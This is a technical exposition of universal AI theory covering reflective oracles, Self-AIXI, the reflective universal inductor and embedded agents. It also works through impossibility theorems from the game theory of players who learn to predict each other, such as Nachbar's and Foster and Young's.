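The usual priors in universal AI give each policy a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its shortest description. These weights sum to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. A program can then also approximate the weighted sum of the policies' probabilities only from below. The forecasts from this sum, like those from Solomonoff's prior, may not be approximable even from below.

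Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a machine Q that has access to its own text. Let S(x) be the weighted sum of the probabilities that the policies in P_O give to an action sequence x, for the percepts received so far. After the actions x, Q outputs action a with probability

S(xa) / ζ(x),

where ζ(x) is the probability that Q's own completed policy gives to the actions x. Q finds ζ(x) by binary search over queries about itself, without running itself. Since this makes the denominator estimable, Q can approximate the whole fraction from below, which is enough for sampling. Any probability left over is the probability that Q never answers, and the oracle completes it. The completed policy of Q is ζ.

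This definition isn't circular, because the forecast at each step uses only Q's completed probabilities at earlier steps. Dominance follows in one line. Completion never lowers a probability, so

ζ(xa) ≥ ζ(x) · S(xa) / ζ(x) = S(xa).

If a policy in P_O has weight w, then S(xa) is at least w times the probability that policy assigns to xa, so ζ dominates every policy in P_O. The policy ζ is also in P_O because it is the completed policy of an oracle machine.

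Suppose the list held only "always R" with weight 1/2 and the coin-flipper with weight 1/4. At the first step, Q outputs R with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, L with probability 1/8, and nothing with probability 1/4. If the oracle adds this 1/4 to L, ζ gives R a probability of 5/8. After R, Q then outputs R with probability (9/16)/(5/8) = 9/10 and L with probability 1/10, which sum to 1. If the oracle instead adds the 1/4 to R, Q's probabilities after R are 9/14 and 1/14, and the oracle has to assign the remaining 2/7. Both versions of ζ dominate the two policies, but neither is the mixture rescaled to sum to 1.

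P_O also contains a version of ζ's contrary policy, which asks the oracle whether ζ presses R with probability above 1/2 and presses R only if the answer is no. ζ dominates this policy, as it does every policy in P_O. Whenever ζ's forecast is not exactly 1/2, the policy makes the press to which ζ gave the lower probability, which adds at least ln 2 to ζ's expected total error. Dominance with constant c limits that total to ln(1/c), so the expected number of such steps is at most log₂(1/c), or about 20 if c is one in a million. At every other step, ζ's forecast is exactly 1/2 and the policy's press is random. Wyeth and colleagues note that the oracle can produce these exact ties because its power to complete machines gives it enough influence over the mixture. They also explain why John Nachbar's impossibility theorem for players who learn about each other does not rule out this class.

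### Self-AIXI's policy in the class

With ζ in P_O, a machine with the oracle can sample from ζ. If it can also sample from ξ, it can use both to sample futures, and one query then gives the action that Self-AIXI prefers. The resulting policy is therefore itself the policy of an oracle machine. Wyeth and colleagues prove two versions of this result, with different assumptions about environments.

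Wyeth and colleagues' Theorem 30 shows that P_O contains a policy π_S for ζ and ξ if the class M of environments has a dominant mixture ξ whose forecasts an ordinary program can estimate. This condition holds, for example, if M contains finitely many estimable environments, or if a program lists estimable environments together with computable weights. It fails if M contains every estimable environment, because the mixture over them, like the one over all computable policies, is not estimable. An agent covered by the theorem can therefore face an estimable environment outside M, which is why they call the result "somewhat less interesting".

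Theorem 31 removes this restriction by letting environments use the oracle too. M then contains every environment whose percepts some oracle machine generates, with the oracle completing the environment where necessary. This class includes all estimable environments, and the mixture construction gives it its own dominant ξ. With ζ and ξ built this way, P_O again contains a policy π_S.

The second version needs a typed oracle, which takes queries about both actions and percepts, because machines that produce percepts need completion just as policies do. For each machine and history, the oracle makes the action probabilities sum to 1 and, separately, the percept probabilities sum to 1. Two separate oracles would not work, because each would have to answer queries about machines that use the other. The existence proof hardly changes.

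Both theorems concern a π_S that lets the oracle break ties, so they don't cover a Self-AIXI agent that, for example, always presses L when the values are equal. Leike and colleagues note that deterministic optimal policies always exist but are typically not oracle-computable. The assumption π_S ∈ P therefore now holds for an interesting class, but only for a particular π_S. The theorems also don't settle whether a further condition on off-path behaviour, which Catt and colleagues use in their convergence proof, holds.

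The earlier argument against computable policies used an environment that gives no reward until the agent first departs from π_S and then gives reward 1 forever. Under the second theorem, M contains a similar environment. At each step, it sends the oracle the same query as the agent, and it starts giving reward once the agent presses a button that differs from the reply the environment received.

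While the agent has won nothing, its belief in this environment does not fall to zero, so it always assigns some value to a mismatch. If the reply is certain to be R, pressing L wins, so L has some minimum value v, and R must be worth even more because the agent prefers it. At a tie, the button more likely to produce a mismatch is worth at least v/2, and so is the other, since their values are equal. The agent's forecast of its own reward therefore never falls below v/2. But its forecasts also become accurate, so with probability 1 it eventually wins. It wins at an exact tie, when the agent and the environment make separate random draws and get different replies, which could not happen if π_S were deterministic.

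### What the choice of oracle decides

Many reflective oracles satisfy the consistency rule. Wyeth and colleagues describe how to build different ones. They take a set of machines that query the oracle only about one another and fix the replies for those machines in any way that satisfies the rule. There is always an oracle that agrees with these replies and satisfies the rule for all machines.

In the earlier one-round problem, a class containing a coin-flipper and the agent's own policy had three self-consistent solutions. One can write this agent as an oracle machine that estimates its own probability of playing L by binary search, then makes one query to choose between L and R. For each solution, there is a reflective oracle under which the agent behaves that way. The agent's program is the same in all three cases, so the agent earns 1 with one oracle and 0.6 with another only because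 the oracles differ.

Consider a game in which two players each press button L or R, and both want to press the same one. It has three Nash equilibria: both press L, both press R, or each flips a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game like this, there is a reflective oracle under which the agents they define play that equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium, the players' random choices come from the oracle's random replies.

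Which policies the class contains also depends on the oracle. A reflective oracle can assign any output to a machine that never halts, so every policy belongs to the class of some reflective oracle. This includes policies whose actions encode which programs halt. Some reflective oracles therefore encode the halting problem, although no single method extracts it from all of them. Some are also not limit-computable. No class contains every policy, because each class is countable. All the classes share the estimable policies, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether they share any others.

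Agents also need the same oracle to have accurate beliefs about each other. Suppose one of the two players above uses an oracle under which both press L, and the other uses one under which both press R. Each is then certain that the other will press the same button, but they press different ones. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players share an oracle, though they speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They find it more sensible for a single agent to use one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings. The environment does not have to use the oracle, as long as it behaves like an environment in the agent's class.

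## The reflective universal inductor and hypotheses that include the agent

Self-AIXI uses two mixtures, ζ over policies and ξ over environments. Meulemans and colleagues replace them with a single mixture over *universes*. A universe is a joint probability distribution over the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent and its surroundings together. Meulemans and colleagues also define a new predictor for universes, the reflective universal inductor, as an alternative to mixtures built with a reflective oracle.

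### One class of universes

After every history h, a universe λ gives a probability λ(a | h) to each next action and λ(e | h, a) to each next percept. The action probabilities form a policy, and the percept probabilities form an environment. Any policy combined with any environment makes a universe, and a universe that gives every history positive probability splits into exactly one policy and one environment. The policy and environment can be harder to compute than the universe, because their probabilities are ratios of the probabilities that the universe gives to histories.

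Given a countable class of universes with prior weights w(λ), the agent's forecast is the mixture

ρ(h) = Σ_λ w(λ) · λ(h).

An action a multiplies the weight of λ by λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h), and a percept e multiplies it by λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a). Actions and percepts therefore both change the weights on whole universes, unlike in Self-AIXI.

Meulemans and colleagues call agents that use such a mixture embedded, because they model themselves as part of the world. One version plans as AIXI does, maximising over all its future actions and taking only the percept forecasts from ρ. A one-step version, modelled on Self-AIXI, picks the action with the best value, assuming that ρ generates everything afterwards, including the agent's own actions. A k-step planner is intermediate. It maximises over the next k actions and uses ρ to predict the rest.

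The true universe consists of the actual environment and the agent's actual policy, and the agent computes that policy from ρ. The class must therefore include universes that contain an agent using the mixture over that same class. Meulemans and colleagues look for a class that contains

- every computable universe, and
- every universe that results from combining one or more such agents with a computable environment.

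They want as few other universes as possible and count any unnecessary incomputable ones as a drawback. Their condition does not require ρ itself to be in the class.

The universes that a program can approximate from below do not form such a class because an agent that plans with their mixture is harder to compute than the universes themselves, as with AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter called this agent joint AIXI and showed that it fails to learn certain adversarial, incomputable sequences of actions and percepts.

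### An action as evidence about the environment

An agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who may or may not reason as it does. Its class holds four universes, with these prior weights:

| Agent's choice | Opponent's choice | Prior weight | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.4 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.4 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.1 | 0 |
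| Defect | Cooperate | 0.1 | 3 |

Cooperating rules out the two universes in which the agent defects. The weights of the other two become 0.8 and 0.2, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. By the same calculation, defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. It cooperates whenever it assigns a probability above 3/4 to both players making the same choice.

An agent with separate mixtures would start with the same overall probabilities, 1/2 for its own cooperation and 1/2 for the opponent's. Since it could infer nothing about the opponent from its own action, it would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, so it would defect.

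The agent's choice does not cause the opponent's, so a causal decision theorist would object that defecting scores one point more whatever the opponent does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that this reasoning suits an agent that stands outside the system it models. An embedded agent's decision is part of that system, and treating it as an outside intervention discards the information that similar agents tend to act alike. In their view, the agent acts as if its choice decided which universe it lives in.

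The two sides disagree about which comparison should guide a decision. If the prior weights match how often each pairing occurs, agents that cooperate earn 1.6 on average and agents that defect earn 1.4. But each agent that cooperated would have earned one point more by defecting against the same opponent. The evidential calculation also depends on the prior. If the opponent is unrelated to the agent and defects, an agent that cooperates gets 0, and it cannot learn from this in a single round.

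Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly a prior links a policy π to an environment ν by their degree of functional similarity,

S = ln [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ],

where w(π, ν) is the weight of the universe that combines them, and w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of the universes that contain each. In the example, S is ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.47 for the universes in which the choices match and ln(0.1/0.25) = −0.92 for the others. If S is zero for every universe, the joint prior is a product of two separate priors, and the one-step agent makes the same choices as Self-AIXI with the evidential formula.

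A linked prior can also speed up learning. In the earlier example, the policy had prior weight 1/100 and the environment 1/50, so separate mixtures gave the true combination a weight of 1/5,000. That limits the total expected forecasting error to ln 5,000, or about 8.5. If a joint prior gives the combination a weight of 1/200, the limit falls to about 5.3. The difference, 3.2, is the value of S for that combination. When S is negative, the limit is higher than with separate mixtures.

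These figures are only upper limits on the error. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a strongly linked prior and its unlinked counterpart sometimes produce identical forecasts. They also find that the joint mixture's actual error, averaged over all universes with the joint prior's weights, is never larger than that of the separate mixtures.

A prior that favours short descriptions automatically links policies and environments. Suppose a policy and an environment both use the same table of 1,000 random bits. Describing them separately takes about 2,000 bits, while describing them together takes about 1,000, so the prior gives the combination roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight that separate priors would. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior over universes contains combinations with arbitrarily large S, whichever universal machine defines the prior, so it is never a product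 of separate priors.

Joint beliefs also give errors a new way to persist. The agent may believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a low-reward universe. It then never departs, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the belief.

### Defining the reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues build a class that contains its own agents by describing universes as machines that print bits. They give every action and every percept a binary code word, chosen so that any endless string of bits splits into code words in exactly one way. A machine that keeps printing therefore produces a history of alternating actions and percepts. The machine can also flip coins and query an oracle.

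Let λ_M(x) be the probability that the output of machine M begins with the finite string x. With positive prior weights w(M) that a program can approximate from below, the mixture over all machines and its forecast of the next bit b are

ρ(x) = Σ_M w(M) · λ_M(x)

ρ(b | x) = ρ(xb) / ρ(x).

A reflective oracle answers questions about any machine, but the oracle here answers questions only about ρ. A query consists of a bit b, a string x and a rational number p, and asks whether ρ(b | x) is above p. The oracle must reply 1 if the forecast is above p and 0 if it is below, and may again reply at random if the two are equal. If all replies follow this rule, ρ is a reflective universal inductor.

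The definition is circular, because the correct replies depend on ρ, ρ depends on what the machines print, and the machines use the replies.

The machines also have a limit on queries. Before printing each bit, a machine must compute a number N without consulting the oracle, and it can then send at most N queries for that bit. N can be arbitrarily large, and the machine can do any amount of computation between queries.

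### Why the inductor exists

Meulemans and colleagues prove that every prior of this kind has a reflective universal inductor. This follows from the fixed-point theorem behind reflective oracles. Each point is a list of reply probabilities, one for every query. The list determines what the machines print, and therefore ρ. The rule then assigns to the list the set of all lists that would be correct for that ρ. The theorem guarantees that some list belongs to its own set, and that list is an oracle that follows the rule.

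The theorem requires ρ's forecasts to change continuously with the reply probabilities, and the query limit ensures that they do. With limited queries, the machine's probability of printing a given bit for any fixed sequence of coin flips is a polynomial in the reply probabilities, as in the earlier examples with a limited number of calls. Averaging over coin flips and machines preserves continuity. So does dividing by ρ(x), which is never zero because some machine prints x whatever the oracle replies.

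A small class shows what can go wrong without the limit. It holds two machines, each with weight 1/2. One always prints 0. The other, B, keeps asking whether ρ gives the first bit a probability above 1/4 of being 1. It prints 1 as soon as it gets the reply 0. No reply probability is consistent:

- If the oracle always replies 1, B never prints anything. The probability of 1 is then 0, so the reply should have been 0.
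- If the oracle replies 0 with any positive probability, B eventually prints 1 with certainty. The probability of 1 is then 1/2, so the reply should always have been 1.

Now suppose B sends at most n queries and prints nothing if all the replies are 1. If z is the probability of the reply 1, B prints 1 with probability 1 − zⁿ, and ρ gives 1 a probability of (1 − zⁿ)/2. This equals 1/4 when zⁿ is 1/2, so a consistent reply exists for every n. The required z is 1/2 for one query, about 0.93 for ten and about 0.9993 for a thousand. As n grows, z approaches 1, and if z were 1, B would never print.

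A reflective oracle needs no such limit. Suppose a machine keeps asking the oracle whether the machine will print 1 with probability above 1/2, until the reply is 0. The oracle can reply 1 every time, so that the machine never prints anything. The oracle may then treat the machine as if it printed 1, which makes the reply correct. The new oracle cannot treat it this way, because ρ counts only what machines actually print.

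### Agents that use the inductor

Since ρ gives positive weight to every machine in the class, it dominates each of their universes, and by the merging theorem its forecasts converge to the truth in all of them. An agent can find a forecast by binary search, as with a reflective oracle, and can calculate in advance how many queries a given precision requires.

Choosing exactly the best action is harder. With a reflective oracle, the agent can find the best action with one query. This isn't possible with an oracle that answers only questions about ρ, and computing exact action values can take infinitely many queries. Meulemans and colleagues therefore have their agent plan over its next k_t actions at step t and take any action whose value is within ε_t of the best.

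The number of queries for such a choice depends only on k_t, ε_t, the discount factor and the numbers of actions and percepts. For example, a one-step agent with a discount factor of 0.9, two actions, two percepts and an allowed loss of 0.1 can ignore rewards more than 36 steps ahead, because they contribute less than 0.025 to the value of an action. It still has to find the probabilities of more than 10²¹ possible futures for each action. This is far beyond any real computer, but the number is finite and the agent can calculate it beforehand, so the agent satisfies the query limit.

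Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for every computable schedule of k_t and positive ε_t, some machine within the query limit carries out such a policy. A single machine can print the whole history by running this machine and an environment's machine in turn, with each reading what the other has printed. If the environment's machine also obeys the limit, the combined universe is in the class. The same holds for several agents in one environment. The class therefore contains the agents that use its own mixture, if they are allowed a loss of ε_t at each step. Over time, the loss can shrink towards zero and the planning depth can grow without limit.

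They also build embedded agents with a reflective oracle, by extending the methods of Leike and colleagues and of Wyeth and colleagues to universes. The resulting class includes agents that take exactly the best action, whether they plan to a fixed depth or over an infinite future.

### How the two constructions compare

| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query is about | The output of any oracle machine | The next-bit forecast of the mixture ρ |
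| A machine that stops answering | The oracle assigns its missing probability to some output | Its missing probability stays out of the forecasts |
| Hypotheses | All oracle machines, after completion | Oracle machines that obey the query limit |
| Agents in the class | Exact planners, including over an infinite future | Planners with a finite depth and a small allowed loss |
| Priors | Agents with different priors can share one oracle | All agents use the prior built into the oracle |
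| Computability | Some reflective oracles are limit-computable | The existence theorem sets no level |
| Uniqueness | Many oracles satisfy the rule | For some priors, more than one inductor exists |

The treatment of silent machines changes the forecasts. In the earlier list, "always R" has weight 1/2 and a coin-flipper has weight 1/4. Suppose the remaining 1/4 goes to a machine that never prints. The inductor leaves out that 1/4, so it forecasts R with probability 5/8. A reflective oracle has to divide it between R and L, so the forecast of R can be anything from 5/8 to 7/8, depending on the oracle.

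The difference also affects the values of actions. Meulemans and colleagues suggest interpreting the missing probability as the chance that the universe, and the agent with it, ceases to exist. This chance lowers an action's value because the agent receives no reward after that. If a reflective oracle assigns the missing probability to ordinary percepts, those percepts may carry rewards.

Meulemans and colleagues consider the arbitrary filling a conceptual drawback of reflective oracles, because it has nothing to do with how simple a machine is. They add that it matters little for prediction. A mixture built with a reflective oracle still converges to the truth, with the same bound on its total error, as long as the true universe never stops.

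They leave open whether a prior determines its inductor uniquely, but some priors do not. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether ρ assigns probability above 1/2 to the first bit being 1, prints the reply and then prints zeros forever. Suppose the prior gives this machine weight 0.9 and all other machines a total weight of 0.1. If the oracle always replies 1 to this query, ρ assigns probability at least 0.9 to the first bit being 1, so the reply is correct. If the oracle always replies 0, that probability is at most 0.1, so 0 is also correct. In both cases, the fixed-point argument supplies consistent replies to all other queries. The same prior therefore has two inductors with opposite forecasts of the first bit.

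Neither oracle is computable, because either one gives access to a forecaster that learns every computable universe. A program can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, but the existence theorem for the inductor does not show whether one can approximate a suitable oracle this way.

Meulemans and colleagues list the need for a shared oracle as a limitation of both constructions, since the agents' beliefs about one another agree only because a fixed point was settled before the agents met. With the inductor, the agents must also share a prior. Meulemans and colleagues leave to future work how to combine the advantages of the two oracles and how to reach approximate agreement without a shared one.

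## Impossibility theorems for players who learn about each other

Game theorists studied the containment problem before anyone had defined a self-predicting agent. The players in their models have no shared oracle. If one player's best response is outside the class of strategies (policies) that the others consider possible, the others may never learn to predict it.

### Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem

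In an infinitely repeated game, the players face the same choice in every round, see each other's actions and discount later payoffs. Each player knows its own payoffs but need not know anyone else's, or whether the others are rational. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and in an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by doing so.

Kalai and Lehrer assume that the true distribution of play is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs. They show that, for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a time after which play closely resembles that of an ε-equilibrium. The proof relies largely on the merging theorem, which makes each player's forecast of the whole future accurate. A best response to an accurate forecast is nearly a best response to what the opponents really do.

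The theorem describes play but not complete strategies, because the players may remain wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. It also guarantees only approximate equilibria. *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2015) shows that play may never come to resemble play in any exact equilibrium. There can always be some event about the infinite future that is certain in actual play but has probability zero in the equilibrium.

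In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, and the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser 0. Suppose each player is sure that the other tosses a coin with a fixed unknown bias, and starts with a uniform prior over that bias. Each then forecasts the other's next move by Laplace's rule. Unless the forecast is exactly 1/2, one side is strictly better, and the player shows that side for certain. Neither player is tossing a coin with a fixed bias, so neither player's strategy is among those the other considers possible.

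This procedure is almost the same as fictitious play, a classic learning rule in which players respond to the observed frequencies of each other's actions. In matching pennies the frequencies converge to one half, so play looks something like equilibrium to an outside observer. But each player still assigns a probability of about 1/2 to an action that its opponent is certain to take. Nachbar (2003) remarks in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than its opponent.

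### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar proved a first impossibility theorem in 1997. The later paper, which a journal published in 2005, extends it to players who randomise and accept a small loss at the same time. It concerns a class of strategies for each player, which one can think of as the strategies that the opponent considers possible. The theorem combines four conditions:

- Learnability: whenever both players use strategies from the class, each player's forecasts of the other's next action become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds.
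- Caution and symmetry: if one player's class contains a deterministic strategy, the other's class contains its relabelled versions. For example, if the matcher's class has a rule for when to show heads, the mismatcher's class has a rule that shows tails at those times and heads otherwise. (The relabelling may fail in a vanishing share of rounds.)
- Purity: there is a fixed ν > 0 such that, for every strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions to which the original gives probability above ν.
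- Consistency: for every ε > 0, each player has a strategy in its class that is within ε of a best response to its beliefs, after every history that the player's beliefs and strategy allow.

Caution, symmetry and purity hold for most classes one would define by limiting complexity. Nachbar's examples are strategies that remember a fixed number of rounds, strategies that finite automata can carry out, and strategies that programs can carry out, with or without random choices. Any countable class can be made learnable by giving every strategy in it positive weight.

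The theorem is that, in a large set of games, no beliefs and classes meet all four conditions. The conditions conflict at every discount factor if, for both players, the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a fixed action is less than the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold it when it knows how the opponent randomises. In matching pennies these payoffs are 0 and 1/2. In a wider set of games, where no action is weakly dominant (at least as good as every other action whatever the opponent does), the conditions conflict when the players are sufficiently impatient. The theorem does not apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is weakly dominant in each round.

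### The conflict in matching pennies

The proof builds an opponent that Nachbar calls an "evil twin". For the matcher, it goes as follows:

1. Take any deterministic strategy s in the matcher's class. By caution and symmetry, the mismatcher's class contains a strategy that shows the opposite side to s in almost every round when the two meet.
2. By learnability, a matcher that uses s against this twin comes to forecast the twin's actions, so it expects to lose almost every round if it continues with s.
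3. Tossing a fair coin would win half the rounds against any opponent, so s is not a best response to the matcher's own beliefs. Since s was arbitrary, no deterministic strategy in the class is.
4. Suppose a randomised strategy in the class were a best response. A best response gives positive probability only to best actions, so the deterministic strategy that purity supplies would be a best response too, contrary to step 3.

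The impossibility remains even if strategies may be slightly suboptimal. If a strategy is within ε of optimal after every history, and its deterministic companion takes only actions that the strategy plays with probability above ν, then the companion is within ε/((1 − γ)ν) of optimal. This bound is 20ε when γ = 0.9 and ν = 1/2. By Step 3, the companion loses about 1/2, so ε must be at least about 0.025.

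The class of all computable strategies, including randomized ones, satisfies learnability, caution, symmetry and purity, so by this argument it must fail consistency. In repeated matching pennies, a player who thinks every computable strategy is possible has no nearly optimal computable reply.

### Foster and Young's perturbed payoffs

Nachbar's conclusion depends on which policies belong in a class. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, make the payoffs uncertain and put no restrictions on the players' beliefs, learning rules or patience. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution, then stays fixed. Every player knows the distribution but sees only its own payoffs.

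Suppose the matcher gets x for agreeing on heads, y for agreeing on tails and 0 otherwise. If it forecasts heads with probability 0.4, then heads is worth 0.4x and tails 0.6y, so it is indifferent only if x = 1.5y. This has probability zero when x and y come from a continuous distribution. The same is true of its forecast after any history, because the forecast depends on the history and not on the payoffs drawn. There are finitely many histories of each length, hence countably many in total. With probability 1, therefore, the matcher is never indifferent.

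A rational player who is never indifferent never randomises. When two such players play matching pennies and care only about the current round, at least one player's forecast is therefore badly wrong in every round. If the matcher is certain to show heads, for example, a mismatcher with a good forecast shows tails, but a matcher with a good forecast of that would show tails too. Foster and Young extend the result to players who care about the future. They show that in some games, with probability 1, some player's average squared forecasting error never goes to zero and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

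The theorem compares a forecast with the strategy of one particular opponent. Players who reason correctly from the distribution of payoffs may forecast heads with probability 1/2 and be right on average over all the opponents they might face, but Foster and Young point out that they are still wrong about almost every individual opponent. Nachbar considers the theorem's standard too strong for games with private payoffs. He would instead require players to learn how an opponent's strategy depends on its payoffs, and by that standard private payoffs can be compatible with learning.

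### The reply from the oracle construction

The class P_O of policies that machines with a reflective oracle can carry out satisfies three of Nachbar's conditions. It satisfies learnability because its mixture ζ dominates it, and caution and symmetry because any computable change to a policy in P_O gives another policy in P_O. P_O also contains best responses to ζ. The theorem therefore implies that purity fails, and Wyeth and colleagues give a policy for which it does.

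The oracle machines can be listed as T₁, T₂, and so on. At step t, the new policy queries the oracle on whether T_t would press R after the current history with probability above 1/2, and it presses L if the reply is 1 and R if the reply is 0. Every deterministic policy in P_O is some machine T_t on this list, and at step t the new policy is certain to press the button that this machine would not press. So every deterministic policy in P_O at some step takes an action to which the new policy gives probability zero.

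The new policy is on the list, because an oracle machine carries it out. When its own turn comes, it behaves like the liar machine and presses each button with probability 1/2. This happens infinitely often, because infinitely many machines carry out the same policy.

Nachbar notes that the theorem still holds if purity requires only a nearly deterministic companion, such as one that takes one action with probability 0.99. The same policy shows that this weaker condition is violated too, because at each machine's own step, if the machine presses one button with probability 0.99, the new policy presses the other.

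In matching pennies, steps 1 to 3 of Nachbar's proof still apply to P_O, so no deterministic policy in P_O is a best response to ζ. The best responses in P_O randomise at exact ties, with probabilities the oracle determines. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, and Wyeth and colleagues conclude that players whose beliefs are given by ζ converge to approximate equilibria of any computable repeated game. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

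Wyeth and colleagues reply to Foster and Young that P_O is countable and each policy in it has positive weight. Rewards with arbitrary real perturbations therefore fall outside the setting. The two results are compatible because Foster and Young's holds with probability 1 over the payoffs, and a draw from a continuous distribution is computable with probability 0. Within P_O, the oracle can still produce the exact ties that randomising requires.

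### How satisfying the reply is

Nachbar justifies purity as a form of prudence. A player who considers a randomised strategy possible should also allow for at least one comparatively simple variant without randomisation, such as always taking the likelier action. For ordinary programs, this variant is easy to compute. For machines with an oracle, it requires a fixed rule for breaking exact ties, but the oracle answers at random in those cases. The class therefore lacks such variants because its machines cannot carry them out, which is a better reason than excluding them by hand to save the theorem.

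The exclusion of arbitrary real payoffs also matters for real players, who need only finitely many digits, because the guarantee weakens as payoffs become more precise. If an opponent's policy depends on k random binary digits of its payoffs, a prior that halves a program's weight for every extra bit gives the policy about 2⁻ᵏ times the weight it would otherwise have. The limit on total forecasting error rises by about 0.69k, or 14 for twenty digits, and no finite limit covers all possible draws.

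A larger doubt is where the coordination comes from. In Nachbar's view, learnable and consistent beliefs must have some kind of equilibrium assumption built in, and in the oracle construction the shared oracle supplies it. An indifferent matcher gains nothing by randomising at the rate that keeps the mismatcher indifferent, and uses that rate only because the oracle's replies have it. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a player with a private strategy to choose one that belongs to a Nash equilibrium. For example, someone whose opponent at rock, paper, scissors has usually played rock might naturally play paper. The construction proves that a large class can be learnable, cautious, symmetric and consistent, but players without a common oracle still face the earlier difficulties.

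### Later answers from economics

In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) instead questions Nachbar's learnability condition, which requires players to learn every combination of strategies in the class, even those that rational players would never use.

Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and both get 1 if the sides match and 0 otherwise. Against a player that always shows heads, the evil twin always shows tails. Both then get 0 every round, so an optimising twin would switch to heads. Norman therefore requires only that players learn the play that their own nearly optimal strategies generate. He proves that this weaker requirement, together with consistency, still leads to approximate equilibrium.

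The weaker requirement removes the conflict in many coordination games. Norman's test replaces the worst possible opponent with one that plays a best response in the current round. In the coordination game, the player gets a payoff of 1 against such an opponent, while the worst possible opponent could hold it to 1/2. In matching pennies, the player gets 0 against the best-responding opponent, so the conflict remains, at least for impatient players.

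One of Norman's positive results is about games in which the players win by choosing the same action. Both players know a bound on how many rounds the other's strategy can remember, and both have a uniform prior over the class of all strategies within that bound. If the bound is high enough, the class contains strategies that are close to optimal along the play they generate, and the players learn to predict that play. The class still lacks good replies after some histories, but optimal play doesn't reach those histories. The proof would fail if the players knew only that the other's memory was finite.

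Norman also describes work by Yuichi Noguchi, who constructs beliefs under which Bayesian learners approach equilibrium in any finite game. These learners expect to face players who test hypotheses about each other and search at random for new ones. Noguchi's players have slightly perturbed payoffs and respond smoothly, so the result is not a counterexample for exact optimisers in matching pennies. Norman concludes that equilibria in which players must randomise are still the difficult case.

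### A lone agent that predicts only itself

Wyeth and colleagues leave the general connection between the grain-of-truth problem and self-prediction to future work. One important difference between the two problems is that a matching-pennies player gains by being hard to predict, while a lone self-predictor plans better when it predicts itself correctly.

For a lone agent, the evil twin, a policy in P that always does the opposite, is only a hypothesis about the agent, and it loses weight as soon as the agent acts. All four conditions can then hold together, as they do for the earlier agent that knew both buttons and considered every computable policy possible. Its class is learnable under ζ, is closed under relabelling the buttons, and contains a deterministic companion for each randomised policy. The class also contains the agent's own policy, "always press R", which is optimal. Nachbar's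 theorem does not apply because, without an opponent, pressing R is weakly dominant.

A lone agent doesn't need full learnability either. Its forecast only needs to become accurate for the policy it follows, much as Norman's players only need to learn optimal play. Its policy can also be pure, because a deterministic agent loses nothing by being predictable.

Foster and Young's perturbations can even help P contain the agent's own policy. If both buttons give the same reward, P may lack the policy the agent follows. A small random change to each reward makes one button better with probability 1, and an agent with discount factor 0.4 then presses that button forever, as in the example with two known buttons. It is then enough for P to contain "always L" and "always R".

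Consistency still matters, because it corresponds to the assumption that π_S belongs to P. It can fail even without an opponent, as in the example where exact ties made the agent's policy incomputable. Self-prediction also shares a difficulty with coordination games. One can treat the agent's present and later choices as moves by different players who all want the same total reward. These players may settle on a poor solution, as the agent did when it took 0.6 because it expected to play badly after the action that could have earned it 1.

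The theorems apply again when the environment contains other learners. An agent that plays matching pennies against a similar agent has to predict its opponent through the environment mixture ξ, so Nachbar's conditions apply to the opponents that M allows. The agent's forecast of itself must now also describe an agent that randomises. Meulemans and colleagues use a different solution concept, the subjective embedded equilibrium, for agents with joint beliefs about themselves and their surroundings, because such agents treat their own actions as evidence about what the others will do.

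## What an agent inside its own class is guaranteed

If P contains π_S with positive weight, the agent's forecast of its own actions becomes accurate on the histories it produces. But an agent can predict itself accurately and still act badly, so π_S being in P is not enough to prove that the agent performs well.

The main result in the 2023 paper on Self-AIXI, Theorem 16, compares Self-AIXI with AIXI. It states that if π_S is in P and meets one further condition, then

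E[ V^opt(h) − V^S(h) ] → 0 as the history h grows.

V^opt is the optimal value, which AIXI attains, and V^S is the value of following π_S. Both use the mixture ξ as the environment, and E averages over the histories that π_S and ξ produce together.

### The agent does at least as well as its forecast

Let V^ζ(h) be the value of behaving as ζ forecasts from h onwards. For every history,

V^S(h) ≥ max_a Q^ζ(h, a) ≥ V^ζ(h).

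The right-hand inequality holds because, as noted earlier, the highest action value is at least the average under ζ. For the left-hand inequality, suppose the agent takes its best action now and then behaves as ζ forecasts, which is worth max_a Q^ζ(h, a). If it also takes its best action at the next step before reverting to ζ, it does at least as well, by the right-hand inequality for the longer history. Each further step of this kind never lowers the value, and what happens more than n steps ahead changes the total by at most γⁿ. Following π_S forever is therefore worth at least max_a Q^ζ(h, a).

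This argument, called policy improvement, holds for any P, but only with the evidential formula, because under the causal formula the best action can be worth less than the predicted behaviour.

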